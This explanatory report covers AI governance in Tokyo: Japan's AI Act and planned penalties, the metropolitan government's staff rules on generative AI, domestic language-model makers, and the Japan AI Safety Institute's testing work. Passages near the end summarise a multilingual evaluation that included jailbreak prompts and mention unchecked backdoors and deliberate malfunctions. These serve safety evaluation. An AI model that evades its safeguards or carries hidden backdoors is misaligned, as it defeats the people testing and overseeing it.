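# Artificial intelligence in Tokyo: the metropolitan government's staff rules and Japan's main AI laboratories

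## Who governs AI in Tokyo and who builds it there

Tokyo, Japan's capital, is home to most of the country's best-known AI developers. The national government, with its parliament, the Diet, makes Japan's AI law. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government runs Tokyo as a prefecture under an elected governor, who has been Yuriko Koike since 2016. It has an AI strategy council and guidelines on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request), but the guidelines bind only its own staff. A start-up in Shibuya that trains a language model is subject to national law, and the metropolitan guidelines matter to it mainly if it wants to sell to the metropolitan government.

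Japan's AI Act of 2025 gives local governments responsibilities of their own, and Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the measures of national and local governments, as the law-firm network One Asia Lawyers explains in *日本の AI 法制* (2026). The governor can therefore cite the Act when asking a developer to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Prefectures may also pass ordinances within the limits of national law. In 2025, Tottori, in western Japan, used an ordinance to ban the use of generative AI to make sexual images from photographs of real children. Tokyo does not appear to have an ordinance aimed at AI developers.

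### What the AI Act requires

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Most of its 28 articles apply to the state. According to One Asia Lawyers, only Article 7 applies to companies in substance. Under that article, businesses must endeavour to use AI to make their work more efficient and to create new industries, and they have a stronger duty to cooperate with government measures. The article covers firms that develop or sell AI as well as firms whose employees only use a chatbot at work. The responsible minister told the lower house in April 2025 that it would also cover foreign companies that do business with people in Japan.

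Japan's AI Act urges companies to use more AI, while the European Union's AI Act sets prohibitions and fines. The Cabinet Office's page on the Japanese law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives two reasons for it: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many citizens are anxious about the risks. The drafters focused mainly on the lag.

Article 16 is the main tool for addressing the risks. Under it, the government gathers information on AI and analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. It must then act on its findings by giving companies guidance and advice. Press reports have suggested that officials might publish the names of offending firms, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the advice.

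Much of the rest is voluntary. In December 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, a body of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, adopted a non-binding guideline that asks developers to involve senior management in monitoring AI, explain where training data came from, and work on techniques such as watermarks that identify AI output. Two ministries publish a more practical handbook for businesses, which is also non-binding. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the national body that tests AI systems, is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Post Election Japan*.

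Older laws on copyright and personal data bind developers, and they may matter more than the AI Act to a company training a model. In 2026 the Diet amended the personal-data law to let an organisation pass personal data to a third party without the person's consent, provided the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics. Breaches of the conditions carry penalties.

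### The AI Basic Plan and its early revision

The AI Act also requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025. Hogan Lovells describes it as a strategy for getting AI into use rather than a regulatory code. The government meant to update the plan every year, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), but the first edition lasted less than seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early review to rapid advances in the technology. Officials were thinking of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks they could enable.

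The Cabinet adopted the replacement, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), on 14 July 2026. It focuses on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that plan a task, carry it out, check the result and revise. It also introduces the aim of "AI Sovereignty", which means that Japan should avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company and should be able to keep its systems running if a supplier drops out. To lead by example, the government has given 180,000 of its employees access to a generative AI platform called GENAI, and it wants more Japanese models on the platform. It also plans to release GENAI as open-source software, which would let local governments adopt it. This is one of the few parts of the national plan that might change the software metropolitan officials use.

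The plan often uses verbs like "promote", but most of its entries name a responsible ministry without specifying an amount of money. It acknowledges that by 2025 the gap between Japan and faster-growing countries had widened in both AI use and private investment, which helps to explain the urgency.

### A law about to get penalties

The July plan also promised a continuous review of the AI Act. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October 2026 and had an outline of legal changes by 18 November. According to the outline, some businesses did not cooperate when the government ran inquiries under Article 16, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports from the Cabinet Office papers. The outline names neither the businesses nor the inquiries, but their lack of cooperation supports the long-standing objection that a duty without a penalty would be ignored.

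The working group proposes rules only for providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. The government could recommend changes and then order them. Penalties would apply only to a provider that defied a reporting duty or an order, so poor precautions alone would not be punishable. The rules would also cover foreign providers if people in Japan use their service to a certain extent. The group was wary of putting the same duties on firms that only build someone else's model into a product.

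The outline did not specify how capable a model must be for the law to apply. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. If Japan chose a threshold in that range, some Tokyo developers might fall outside the law.

On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a report by the Jiji Press news agency, says that the government wants to submit it to the Diet early and that its drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a small technology site and the outline of nine days earlier had no amounts. For now, the Act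 remains in force without penalties.

### Matsuo's laboratory and the research institutes

Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, is the most direct link between Tokyo's laboratories and this legislation. In February 2025 he chaired both expert bodies whose joint report recommended giving government guidelines and fact-finding a legal basis, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The AI Act followed within four months. By April 2026 he was chairing the expert panel on national AI strategy. Its members, listed in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026), include the director of J-AISI, a co-founder of the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and the heads of the AI company ABEJA and the data-centre operator Sakura Internet.

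People who build AI, or rent out the computers for it, therefore advise the government on how to promote and govern it. A country with few experts can hardly avoid this, and the government has still proposed penalties. The advice may help explain why those penalties are so indirect, though the reason given in the outline is that the working group thought it wrong to regulate the development and use of AI as such.

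Matsuo's laboratory is on the university's Hongo campus in central Tokyo. Its courses on deep learning, the technique behind current AI, also admit students from outside the university, and its alumni have founded companies including PKSHA Technology and ELYZA. The laboratory has also built models, including Tanuki, a language model it released in August 2024. A team of mostly outside recruits trained Tanuki with state support.

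The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project has mainly produced research papers rather than models, so it is seldom mentioned in debates about "domestic AI", although it has trained many of the people who work on domestic AI. RIKEN, a national research institute based in Saitama, just outside Tokyo, opened the centre in Nihonbashi in 2016 for a planned ten years. The centre's founding director, Masashi Sugiyama, is also a professor at the University of Tokyo, known for the theory of how machines can learn from incomplete or wrongly labelled data.

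### Who makes Japanese language models

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values set during training. Once set, these values are called weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The label "Japanese model" can cover a wide range of systems, as five Tokyo organisations show.

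| Maker | Model and release | Parameters | Weights | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | 172 billion | Open, along with the training data | From scratch |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2, October 2025 | 30 billion | Closed | From scratch |
| SoftBank, through SB Intuitions | Sarashina2-70B, 2024 | 70 billion | Open | From scratch |
| CyberAgent | CyberAgentLM3, July 2024 | 22 billion | Open | From scratch |
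| CyberAgent | Japanese version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 32 billion | Open | Adapted from a Chinese model |
| ELYZA | Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-70B, June 2024 | 70 billion | Closed, with a smaller open version | Adapted from Meta's Llama 3 |

These releases are one to two years old, and developers replace their models often, but each developer's approach tends to last longer. LLM-jp, an open research group hosted by the National Institute of Informatics in Chiyoda ward, publishes nearly everything so that others can study how such models are built. NTT, the telephone company, sells a compact model that a client can run on a single graphics processor on its own premises. SoftBank, another telecoms group, has focused on large models. CyberAgent, an advertising and games company in Shibuya, has released both compact and large models. ELYZA, which came out of Matsuo's laboratory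 and now belongs to the telecoms group KDDI, is known for adapting foreign models well.

How much "domestic" means for a model depends on the last column of the table. Pre-training builds a model from raw text. It takes most of the computing power and largely determines what the model knows and which languages it handles efficiently. Post-training then adapts the model to a language, a task or a style of behaviour. A company that starts from Meta's Llama 3 can build a model that produces excellent Japanese for a small fraction of the cost, but it inherits Meta's licence terms and choices about data that it often cannot inspect. It also depends on Meta or a similar company to keep releasing new models for free.

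That dependence poses little risk of a foreign supplier cutting Japan off, because the weights of an adapted open-weight model already sit on Japanese machines and nobody abroad can switch them off. It could still bring hidden bias or cost Japan the skill to build such systems, and only pre-training at home helps with those risks. Even a model built from scratch in Tokyo has typically been trained on American-designed chips. The Cabinet Office's plan calls for strengthening both pre-training and post-training, which leaves room for developers who do either to call their work sovereign.

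LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model, one of the most ambitious open models to come out of Tokyo, would fall well below the training-computation thresholds in European and Californian law. It was trained on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the model needed about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is around a fifth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the Californian threshold.

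The state pays part of the cost of AI development. Since February 2024 the economy ministry has run GENIAC, a programme that helps developers of foundation models (large general models that others build on) obtain computing power, find data and meet one another. The University of Tokyo and the National Institute of Informatics took part in its first round. The ministry justifies the programme partly on trade grounds. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, 鶴岡 (2025) puts Japan's digital deficit (what it pays abroad for digital services minus what it earns from them) at 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, and warns that relying entirely on foreign AI would widen it.

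### What the foreign laboratories do in Tokyo

OpenAI opened its Tokyo office, its first in Asia, in April 2024 and announced a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese at the same time. Anthropic opened its Tokyo office in October 2025 and signed an agreement with J-AISI that month. Both offices seem to be for selling to Japanese customers and talking to Japanese officials. The companies develop their main models in the United States.

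On 11 November 2026, the working group on the AI Act heard from six companies. 日本時事新聞 summarises the submissions that the Cabinet Office published; those of OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI are confidential. Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and backed binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be accepted in every country. Google opposed any duties that apply before a model's release, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary, was most concerned that the rules should cover services run from abroad, since otherwise the burden would fall on domestic companies.

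Each company took a position that suits its own business. Anthropic already writes risk reports, and SB Intuitions competes with firms whose servers are overseas. Their positions may still be right, and the outline a week later did cover foreign providers and include a promise to avoid duplicate paperwork.

### How concentrated is it?

All six of those companies have their Japanese head offices in Tokyo. This suggests that the industry is concentrated there, though ministry hearings always favour firms that are nearby and used to being asked. The expert panel under Matsuo is also weighted towards Tokyo. Three of its 14 members work at the University of Tokyo, and Sakura Internet, based in Osaka, is a rare exception among the companies represented. The offices, founders and advisers do seem to be concentrated in the capital, but these lists are weak evidence for the industry as a whole because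 they leave out the smaller firms and factory laboratories where much applied AI work happens.

Much of the computing hardware used for Japanese AI is outside Tokyo. Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, is in Kobe, more than 400 kilometres to the west. ABCI, the public computing system that many Japanese AI researchers use, is in Kashiwa, in neighbouring Chiba. Sakura Internet runs a large data centre at Ishikari in Hokkaido, and SoftBank has been turning part of a former Sharp factory near Osaka into another data centre. NTT also does much of its language research outside Tokyo, in Yokosuka, south of Yokohama.

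National policy encourages AI to spread beyond Tokyo. The Cabinet Office's plan provides for a successor to Fugaku and for the strategic siting of data centres around the country, and it cites the AI Hokkaido Conference and STATION Ai, a start-up hub in Nagoya, as notable local efforts. Much of the equipment that runs AI is in other prefectures, which would limit a Tokyo governor who wanted to regulate AI through land use or electricity.

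## The metropolitan government's rules for its own use of AI

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government can tell its own officials what they may do with AI, though it has little power over the companies that build it. It began work on its rules in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when its Digital Services Bureau (東京都デジタルサービス局) formed a project team to study text-generating AI. From mid-June, about 300 of the bureau's staff tried the software on real work. Staff also shortlisted 103 possible uses, which the bureau sorted in *文章生成AI利活用ガイドライン* (2024), the second version of its guideline. Sixty-one were for generating ideas, 19 were for drafting text and 10 were for writing small spreadsheet programs. The team judged the other 13, mostly searches for facts, unsuitable.

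On 23 August 2023 the bureau issued Version 1.0 of the guideline and opened the software to the whole government. The software was a Microsoft-hosted version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. Before using it, officials had to fill in an application form and take an online course, according to the bureau's summary of Version 1.0 (2023). The outside advisers included Hiroshi Maruyama, a director of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks.

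Version 2.0 followed in April 2024, when most staff moved to Microsoft Copilot. In July 2025 the government adopted an AI strategy for the whole organisation. In March 2026 the bureau published a guideline for departments that want to deploy an AI system and a handbook for officials who use one, both based on the strategy.

### The four rules

Under Version 2.0, officials had to keep highly confidential information out of their prompts. They could not ask for text resembling an existing work, and had to check for resemblance before publishing anything. They also had to check the basis of every answer themselves. To show why, the bureau printed an older model's reply that the prime minister in July 2023 was Yoshihide Suga, who had left office in 2021. Officials had to label any AI text they released to the public unaltered.

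The bureau's handbook, *生成AI利用の手引き* (2026), turns the rules into four checkpoints. It keeps the rules on copyright and checking, but replaces the ban on entering highly confidential information with a request that officials handle it with great care. It also extends the labelling rule to any AI output used outside the government. Under the departmental guideline of the same month, staff still need to label output only when they use it unchanged. An official who rewrites half of an AI-drafted public leaflet would therefore need to label it under the handbook but not under the guideline.

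Officials may use only approved generative AI tools, and may not use generative AI for government work on their own devices. Breaking either rule can lead to disciplinary action. In 2024 the approved tools were the ones the bureau supplied to everyone. The handbook also allows officials to use an outside service with permission.

### Classes A, B and C

Whether an official may type information into an AI tool depends on how the government's cybersecurity policy grades it. The biggest change between the two documents is in the top row.

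| Class | Meaning | Examples | Version 2.0, April 2024 | Handbook, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | As sensitive as a secret document | Personal data, contracts, lawsuits | Barred from every tool | Permitted in the three shared tools |
| B | Less sensitive, but not for immediate publication | Internal notices, unapproved plans, routine procedures | Permitted in approved tools | Permitted in the three shared tools |
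| C | Everything else | Text already on the government's website | Permitted in approved tools | Permitted in the three shared tools |

The three shared tools are Microsoft Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot (which works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams) and a platform, now called A1, for building small AI applications.

An official might hold a video meeting about a resident's application for help with care costs. If the record included the resident's name, address and illness, it would be class A, and under Version 2.0 the official could not paste it into any AI tool. The official could write the summary without AI, or remove the personal details and all other class A information and ask an AI tool to summarise the rest. Removing that information first would save little time overall and is easy to get wrong, because a rare illness and a small neighbourhood can identify somebody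 without a name.

Under the 2026 handbook, which gives almost exactly this case as an example, she can ask Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the meeting as it is. She must still check the summary, and if it contains the resident's details, she must protect it as she would any other class A document. If she builds an application on A1 that draws on such records, she must set it to remove or mask confidential details that the answer does not need. If her department bought its own transcription service, she must check that service's rules, which may forbid confidential input.

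The bureau says it made the change because it has checked the security of the three tools. That may well be enough, and a ban on personal data in every tool is hard to work under in an organisation whose work is largely about people. But in 2024 the bureau justified the ban by pointing out that security depended on the outside supplier, and Microsoft still supplies two of the three tools.

The assurances have also become narrower as the inputs have become more sensitive. Version 2.0 said that the supplier would not train on what officials typed or store it on its servers. The handbook says only that the supplier does not keep inputs for training, and does not say whether it keeps them for other reasons.

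### The October 2023 survey

Two months after the launch, the bureau ran a web survey of staff and received 4,072 responses. It published the results in *都職員のアイデアが詰まった文章生成AI活用事例集* (2024), a collection of 34 example uses. Officials mostly used the software for ideas and drafting. Among users, 66% said they worked more efficiently, 73% that they saved time and 63% that the quality of their work had improved, and 82% wanted to continue. One respondent was glad to hold fewer pointless brainstorming meetings. Another, who already used such models, said the restrictions cancelled out the convenience. Non-users often did not know what the software was good for or how to apply for it.

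These numbers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the software saved the government any work. The percentages leave out everyone who never or hardly ever used it, a group that probably includes people who tried it and gave up. Nobody timed a task with and without the tool, and users may have forgotten to count the minutes they spent checking answers. More people reported saving time than reported working more efficiently, which is a little odd and suggests that respondents were answering from a general impression.

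For about two months in the summer of 2023, the Digital Services Bureau had the software and the other bureaus did not. The metropolitan government could have used the other bureaus as a comparison group and measured how long similar paperwork took in each. The comparison would have been imperfect, since the Digital Services Bureau's staff are presumably more interested in computers than most, but it would have shown more than asking users whether they were satisfied.

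By March 2026, the organisations using A1 had built more than 4,800 applications on it, according to GovTech東京's *統合年次報告2025-2026* (2026). This count does not show how many are still in use.

### What a department must do before it deploys AI

The metropolitan government had 140 AI projects with a combined budget of 18.1 billion yen in the 2025 financial year, according to 東京都デジタルサービス局's *第3回 東京都AI戦略会議* (2025). About 95% of the projects were for the government's own use of AI and 5% supported companies and others, so its rules for its own use of AI matter more than its industrial policy.

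The strategy, *東京都AI戦略* (2025), sorts possible uses of AI by who uses the system and how much it does alone. It covers three areas: services that residents use directly, the work behind those services, and internal office work. Each area has five levels, from looking up information to deciding and acting without a person. Uses marked blue are low-risk, and officials should pursue them actively. Those marked yellow need more care. Uses marked red are not quite banned, but the government will watch how technology and law develop. The strategy gives no examples of systems that act entirely alone.

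The departmental guideline, *東京都AI導入・活用ガイドライン* (2026), breaks the scheme into steps, each marked "required" or "recommended". For example, a department that wants a chatbot to help residents fill in an application form, which is a blue use, must first write down the chatbot's purpose, test the candidate system and check for bias and security problems. Shared tools such as A1 are the default, and a department that wants something else must consult the Digital Services Bureau.

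The department then has to decide which steps people will handle and who will do what if something goes wrong. It must keep logs, prevent the supplier from training on residents' input, and tell users that they are dealing with AI and that the final decision is theirs. It must test the chatbot in realistic conditions before launch, and both someone who knows the work and someone who knows AI must be involved in the decision to release it. After launch, staff must keep checking the chatbot for bias and security problems, and they need another way of doing the job before they retire it. If the department hires a contractor, the contract must specify who owns the results and who is responsible for malfunctions.

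The list is sensible, and a department that followed it would avoid most of the embarrassing failures. The choice of which measures to require and which only to recommend is more questionable. For this chatbot, the guideline does not require the department to show residents the source of an answer or offer to have an official check it. It also does not require the department to keep measuring whether the chatbot is useful, although the general procedure includes a yearly review. Residents would probably notice the first two omissions before anything on the required list. The guideline is stricter where a system helps to decide what service somebody receives, and requires a person to make the final judgement.

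In one earlier project, for example, the government used AI to predict which public-housing flats would soon become empty, and so could offer about 4,000 more homes in the May 2024 round. The model learned from records of about 220,000 households with names removed, and housing staff repeatedly compared its predictions with past rounds. They also had to change the draw to give applicants reserve numbers, since a predicted vacancy may not occur.

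### The AI strategy council

Six outside members advise on the strategy and the guideline. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo is the chair. The others, as listed in 東京都デジタルサービス局's *第5回 東京都AI戦略会議* (2026), are:

- Akiko Murakami, chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo, who is also the director of J-AISI
- Ren Ito, co-founder and chief operating officer of Sakana AI
- Tomoe Ishizumi, chief executive of the American consultancy Palo Alto Insight
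- Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who is also a visiting researcher at RIKEN's AI centre
- Atsushi Okada, a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, who also advised on Version 1.0

The council has influenced the guideline. Under a draft, departments had to get people's consent before collecting their personal data for AI training or output. At the meeting of 2 February 2026, Okada argued that the law does not always require consent and that a blanket rule was unnecessary, according to the minutes (2026). Under the version published in March, departments need only inform people of the purpose. Murakami wanted the government to show how it had checked AI-made leaflets and web pages for copyright problems, and the guideline now includes this where possible.

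Ishizumi asked which principle should take priority if transparency and safety conflict, and Matsuo left such conflicts for the bureau to work out. Murakami described drivers who felt cheated when a navigation system sent them on a longer route to reduce congestion for everyone else. She expected residents to feel the same about public services that treat them differently without explanation. She and Ema both urged the government to talk to residents about their worries, and Matsuo made this one of his closing points.

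The members also disagreed about how to measure success. Ishizumi preferred to start with how often people use a tool, since an unused tool can't produce any other benefit. Murakami replied that scoring departments on usage would make usage the goal. Matsuo would ideally multiply the labour saved by the new value that the freed staff produce, but he admitted that this is hard to measure. Murakami's warning seems the most urgent of the three points, because the government plans to double both the number of its AI projects and their budget.

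### GovTech Tokyo and A1

That plan came from Manabu Miyasaka, a vice-governor and former president of Yahoo Japan. He also chairs GovTech Tokyo, the foundation set up in 2023 to build digital services for the metropolitan government and Tokyo's 62 municipalities. His main idea is that government should be able to build software itself instead of always ordering it from contractors. GovTech Tokyo grew from 21 people in July 2023 to 322 in April 2026, and 59% of them came from the private sector. It still intends to use contractors, but it wants to avoid systems that only one supplier can maintain.

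Miyasaka thinks departments should redesign their work before they bring in AI, rather than add AI to a bad procedure. He told the council about an application process that used to take a year. Officials cut that time to about a tenth by changing the procedure, without using digital technology.

A1 (pronounced "Eiichi"), a platform that GovTech Tokyo built on open-source software, is the clearest result of the in-house approach. An official without programming skills can load a set of manuals, choose a language model and make an application that answers questions from the manuals. Colleagues and other local governments can then reuse the application. The platform reached metropolitan staff in September 2025, and full operation for about 60,000 of them began in April 2026. One set of applications helps officials prepare answers for the metropolitan assembly. Elected members use those answers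 to hold the government to account, so a plausible-sounding mistake in them matters more than one in a welcome speech.

Tokyo's municipalities are further behind. In the 2025 financial year GovTech Tokyo ran 37 support projects to help them use generative AI in their work, and participants rated these 4.7 out of 5. GENAI (also written Gennai), the national government's platform, serves three times as many people as A1. Once it is open-source, a small Tokyo municipality may have two free platforms to choose from. The choice is good for the municipality, but having two platforms looks like duplicated work.

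GovTech Tokyo also appears to be preparing a language model for administrative work. In answers to prospective partners, GovTech東京 (2026) described a project that would start with about one gigabyte of manuals and rules. Officials who do the work would grade and correct the system's answers. One gigabyte is enough to adapt an existing model or give it documents to search, but far too little to train a model from scratch.

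### Takahiro Anno and broad listening

The best-known attempt to use AI in Tokyo politics came from outside the government. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor in July 2024 at 33. An AI avatar with his face and voice answered about 8,600 questions from voters, mostly on a YouTube stream. He also put his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could propose changes. Koike won easily, and Anno came fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes, about 2% of the total.

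Anno also used "broad listening", in which AI collects and groups large numbers of opinions. The software gathers comments, and a language model splits them into separate points. A second model turns each point into a list of numbers, so that points with similar meanings end up close together. The software then groups neighbouring points, and a language model writes a title and summary for each group. A politician can read the resulting map in minutes, while reading all the comments might take weeks.

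GovTech Tokyo made Anno an adviser in November 2024. Around the same time, the metropolitan government used broad listening in the consultation on its long-term plan, the 2050 Tokyo Strategy. It collected opinions from an online form, posts on X, YouTube comments, email and letters, and used AI to group and display them. Broad listening is the part of Anno's campaign that the government most clearly adopted, though it has not created an avatar for the governor.

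Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. The party won 11 seats in the lower-house election of February 2026, giving it 12 in the Diet. Those seats let the party vote on Japan's AI Act but not on the rules for metropolitan staff.

Critics of broad listening object that the people who comment online are not a representative sample of the population. If a third of the points on a map are about childcare, that does not mean a third of residents care about it, and an organised group can make its cause look larger by posting often. Grouping the comments can also hide an unusual but important complaint inside a bland summary. Supporters mostly accept this and recommend the method for finding arguments, not for counting opinions. That seems right, and the method is an improvement on receiving letters that nobody has time to read.

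A harder objection is that a government can collect thousands of opinions this way and still ignore them. Publishing the comments with the map would let residents check the summaries, but only officials can explain what they changed in response. A related problem is that the avatar can promise something the candidate never agreed to.

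## The Japan AI Safety Institute and Tokyo's safety community

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced theirs, and it opened on 14 February 2024. Its director, Akiko Murakami of the metropolitan AI strategy council, works part-time (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, 2026). She has kept her executive post at Sompo, the insurer she joined in 2021 after more than two decades at IBM Japan, so she also works for a company with some interest in how strict Japan's standards are. That matters little while companies are free to ignore J-AISI, but it would matter more if the Diet gave the institute a role in enforcing the law.

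J-AISI is closer to a committee with a small office than to a laboratory. In its July slides, J-AISI (2026) lists 12 participating ministries and agencies, including the National Police Agency and the agriculture ministry. The Cabinet Office leads a council that sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under Murakami assesses projects. The secretariat is inside IPA, the national information technology agency. IPA is also one of five related organisations, along with RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, and the national institutes for industrial technology (AIST) and communications (NICT).

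J-AISI is not a regulator, so it can't demand a copy of a model, order a test or delay a release. It is planned to give technical support when the government investigates harm under the AI Act. In November 2026 the working group on the Act had J-AISI's future role on its agenda, according to 日本時事新聞.

### From guides to tests

J-AISI's best-known products are two guides, both first published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025. The guide to evaluation perspectives groups what a developer should check under ten headings. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists them with a desired state for each. Some are familiar, such as controlling toxic output, protecting privacy and avoiding unfair bias. Others concern the underlying system, such as the quality of its data and whether anyone can verify how it works. The second guide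 covers red teaming, in which testers take an attacker's point of view to test a system's protections.

To turn either guide into a test, a company still had to write questions for each heading and decide what counted as a good answer. Few had the staff to do this, so in September 2025 J-AISI released a free, open-source tool to help.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments. Its staff choose the headings that apply, and the tool sends the chatbot test questions for each one. A second language model scores the replies. Some headings, such as data quality, are hard to judge from a chatbot's replies, so the tool also has a questionnaire for the people who run the system. The hospital can then replace the general questions with its own, for instance about a patient who asks for somebody else's test results.

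About ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Preferred Networks, tried the tool and told J-AISI what was wrong with it. They wanted more ready-made questions for particular industries, and tests in which an attacker tries to manipulate a model over a long conversation. They also suggested using several models as judges, since each has its own biases. Their most basic complaint was that there is no agreed pass mark. The hospital might learn that its chatbot handled 93 of 100 privacy questions acceptably and still not know whether to launch it.

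Experts whom J-AISI interviewed wanted test results to count as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. This seems like one of the better ideas in the report, since it would give firms a legal reason to use a voluntary tool.

J-AISI is also building JAI-Trust, a larger set of Japanese tests, with outside researchers and companies. Eight groups work on subjects including misinformation, data leaks, harm from long conversations with AI, and AI agents. Nearly 500 people attended its public meeting in May 2026, in person or online.

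### A joint test in ten languages

J-AISI belongs to a network of ten institutes and governments that compare ways of testing AI. The network's second joint exercise, first reported at its Paris meeting in February 2025, tested whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in other languages. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan took part with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

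The testers used more than 6,000 prompts to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The prompts were in English or translated into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. A language model judged each answer, and human reviewers also assessed the answers.

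Protections were generally a little weaker outside English, and the models did worst on jailbreaks. The gap varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automated judge and the human reviewers also disagreed in places, so a laboratory that relies on an automated judge may misread its own results in languages its staff don't speak. The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), recommends translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

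Both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how current models behave. The lessons about method remain more useful, and they support J-AISI's case for writing tests in Japanese rather than translating American ones. J-AISI brought the Japanese language and reviewers to the exercise, and the Cabinet Office credits it with leading the network's work on joint testing. A third exercise, reported in July 2025, moved on to agents, testing them on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

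Cooperation with individual countries is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, about 30 people from the Japanese and South Korean institutes met for two days to compare methods, but they announced no joint project.

### Thirty people

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) is unusually frank about the institute's weaknesses. J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at the British institute and 60 each at the American institute and the EU's AI Office. AI specialists are scarce everywhere, and limits on public servants' pay make it harder for J-AISI to hire them. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" because it works across bodies with different rules on handling information. Its layers of governance make it slow to respond.

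In December 2025 the government's draft AI Basic Plan had already called for J-AISI's staff to double "immediately", as Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported, and the final plan included the same commitment. On 19 December the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain.

The doubling had not happened by April 2026, when J-AISI had 31 staff, according to 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper on strengthening the institute. The paper's roadmap sets targets of 60 staff by the end of March 2027 and 100 within three years, but gives no date for reaching 200. The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials by about July, which would bring the total to 44, before any new researchers, if all of them came and nobody left. J-AISI does not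 appear to have published a headcount since, so there is no good evidence that it has reached 60.

J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year set aside 8.8 billion yen (about $55 million) to strengthen the institute, up from 380 million yen in the previous year's. Part of the new money pays AIST to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

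The Cabinet Office judged J-AISI's work more harshly than J-AISI did. It concluded that the institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. Contractors including NEC had developed an automated testing tool that J-AISI published under its own name, and the National Institute of Informatics had made data that J-AISI passed to other countries. J-AISI was not checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's political views. The economy ministry (経済産業省) also blamed weak staffing and budgets in its January plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

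That verdict is now partly out of date. On 30 October 2026 J-AISI published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an earlier evaluation, GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI called the ability of the open-weight models "limited".

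Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, so J-AISI did not need the company's permission to study it. This suits an institute with no legal powers, and the results help Japanese companies decide how quickly to repair their software. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, while a test before release could still change what the developer does.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The Cabinet Office lists what J-AISI's October 2025 memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic covers:

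- sharing information and good practice on evaluating models
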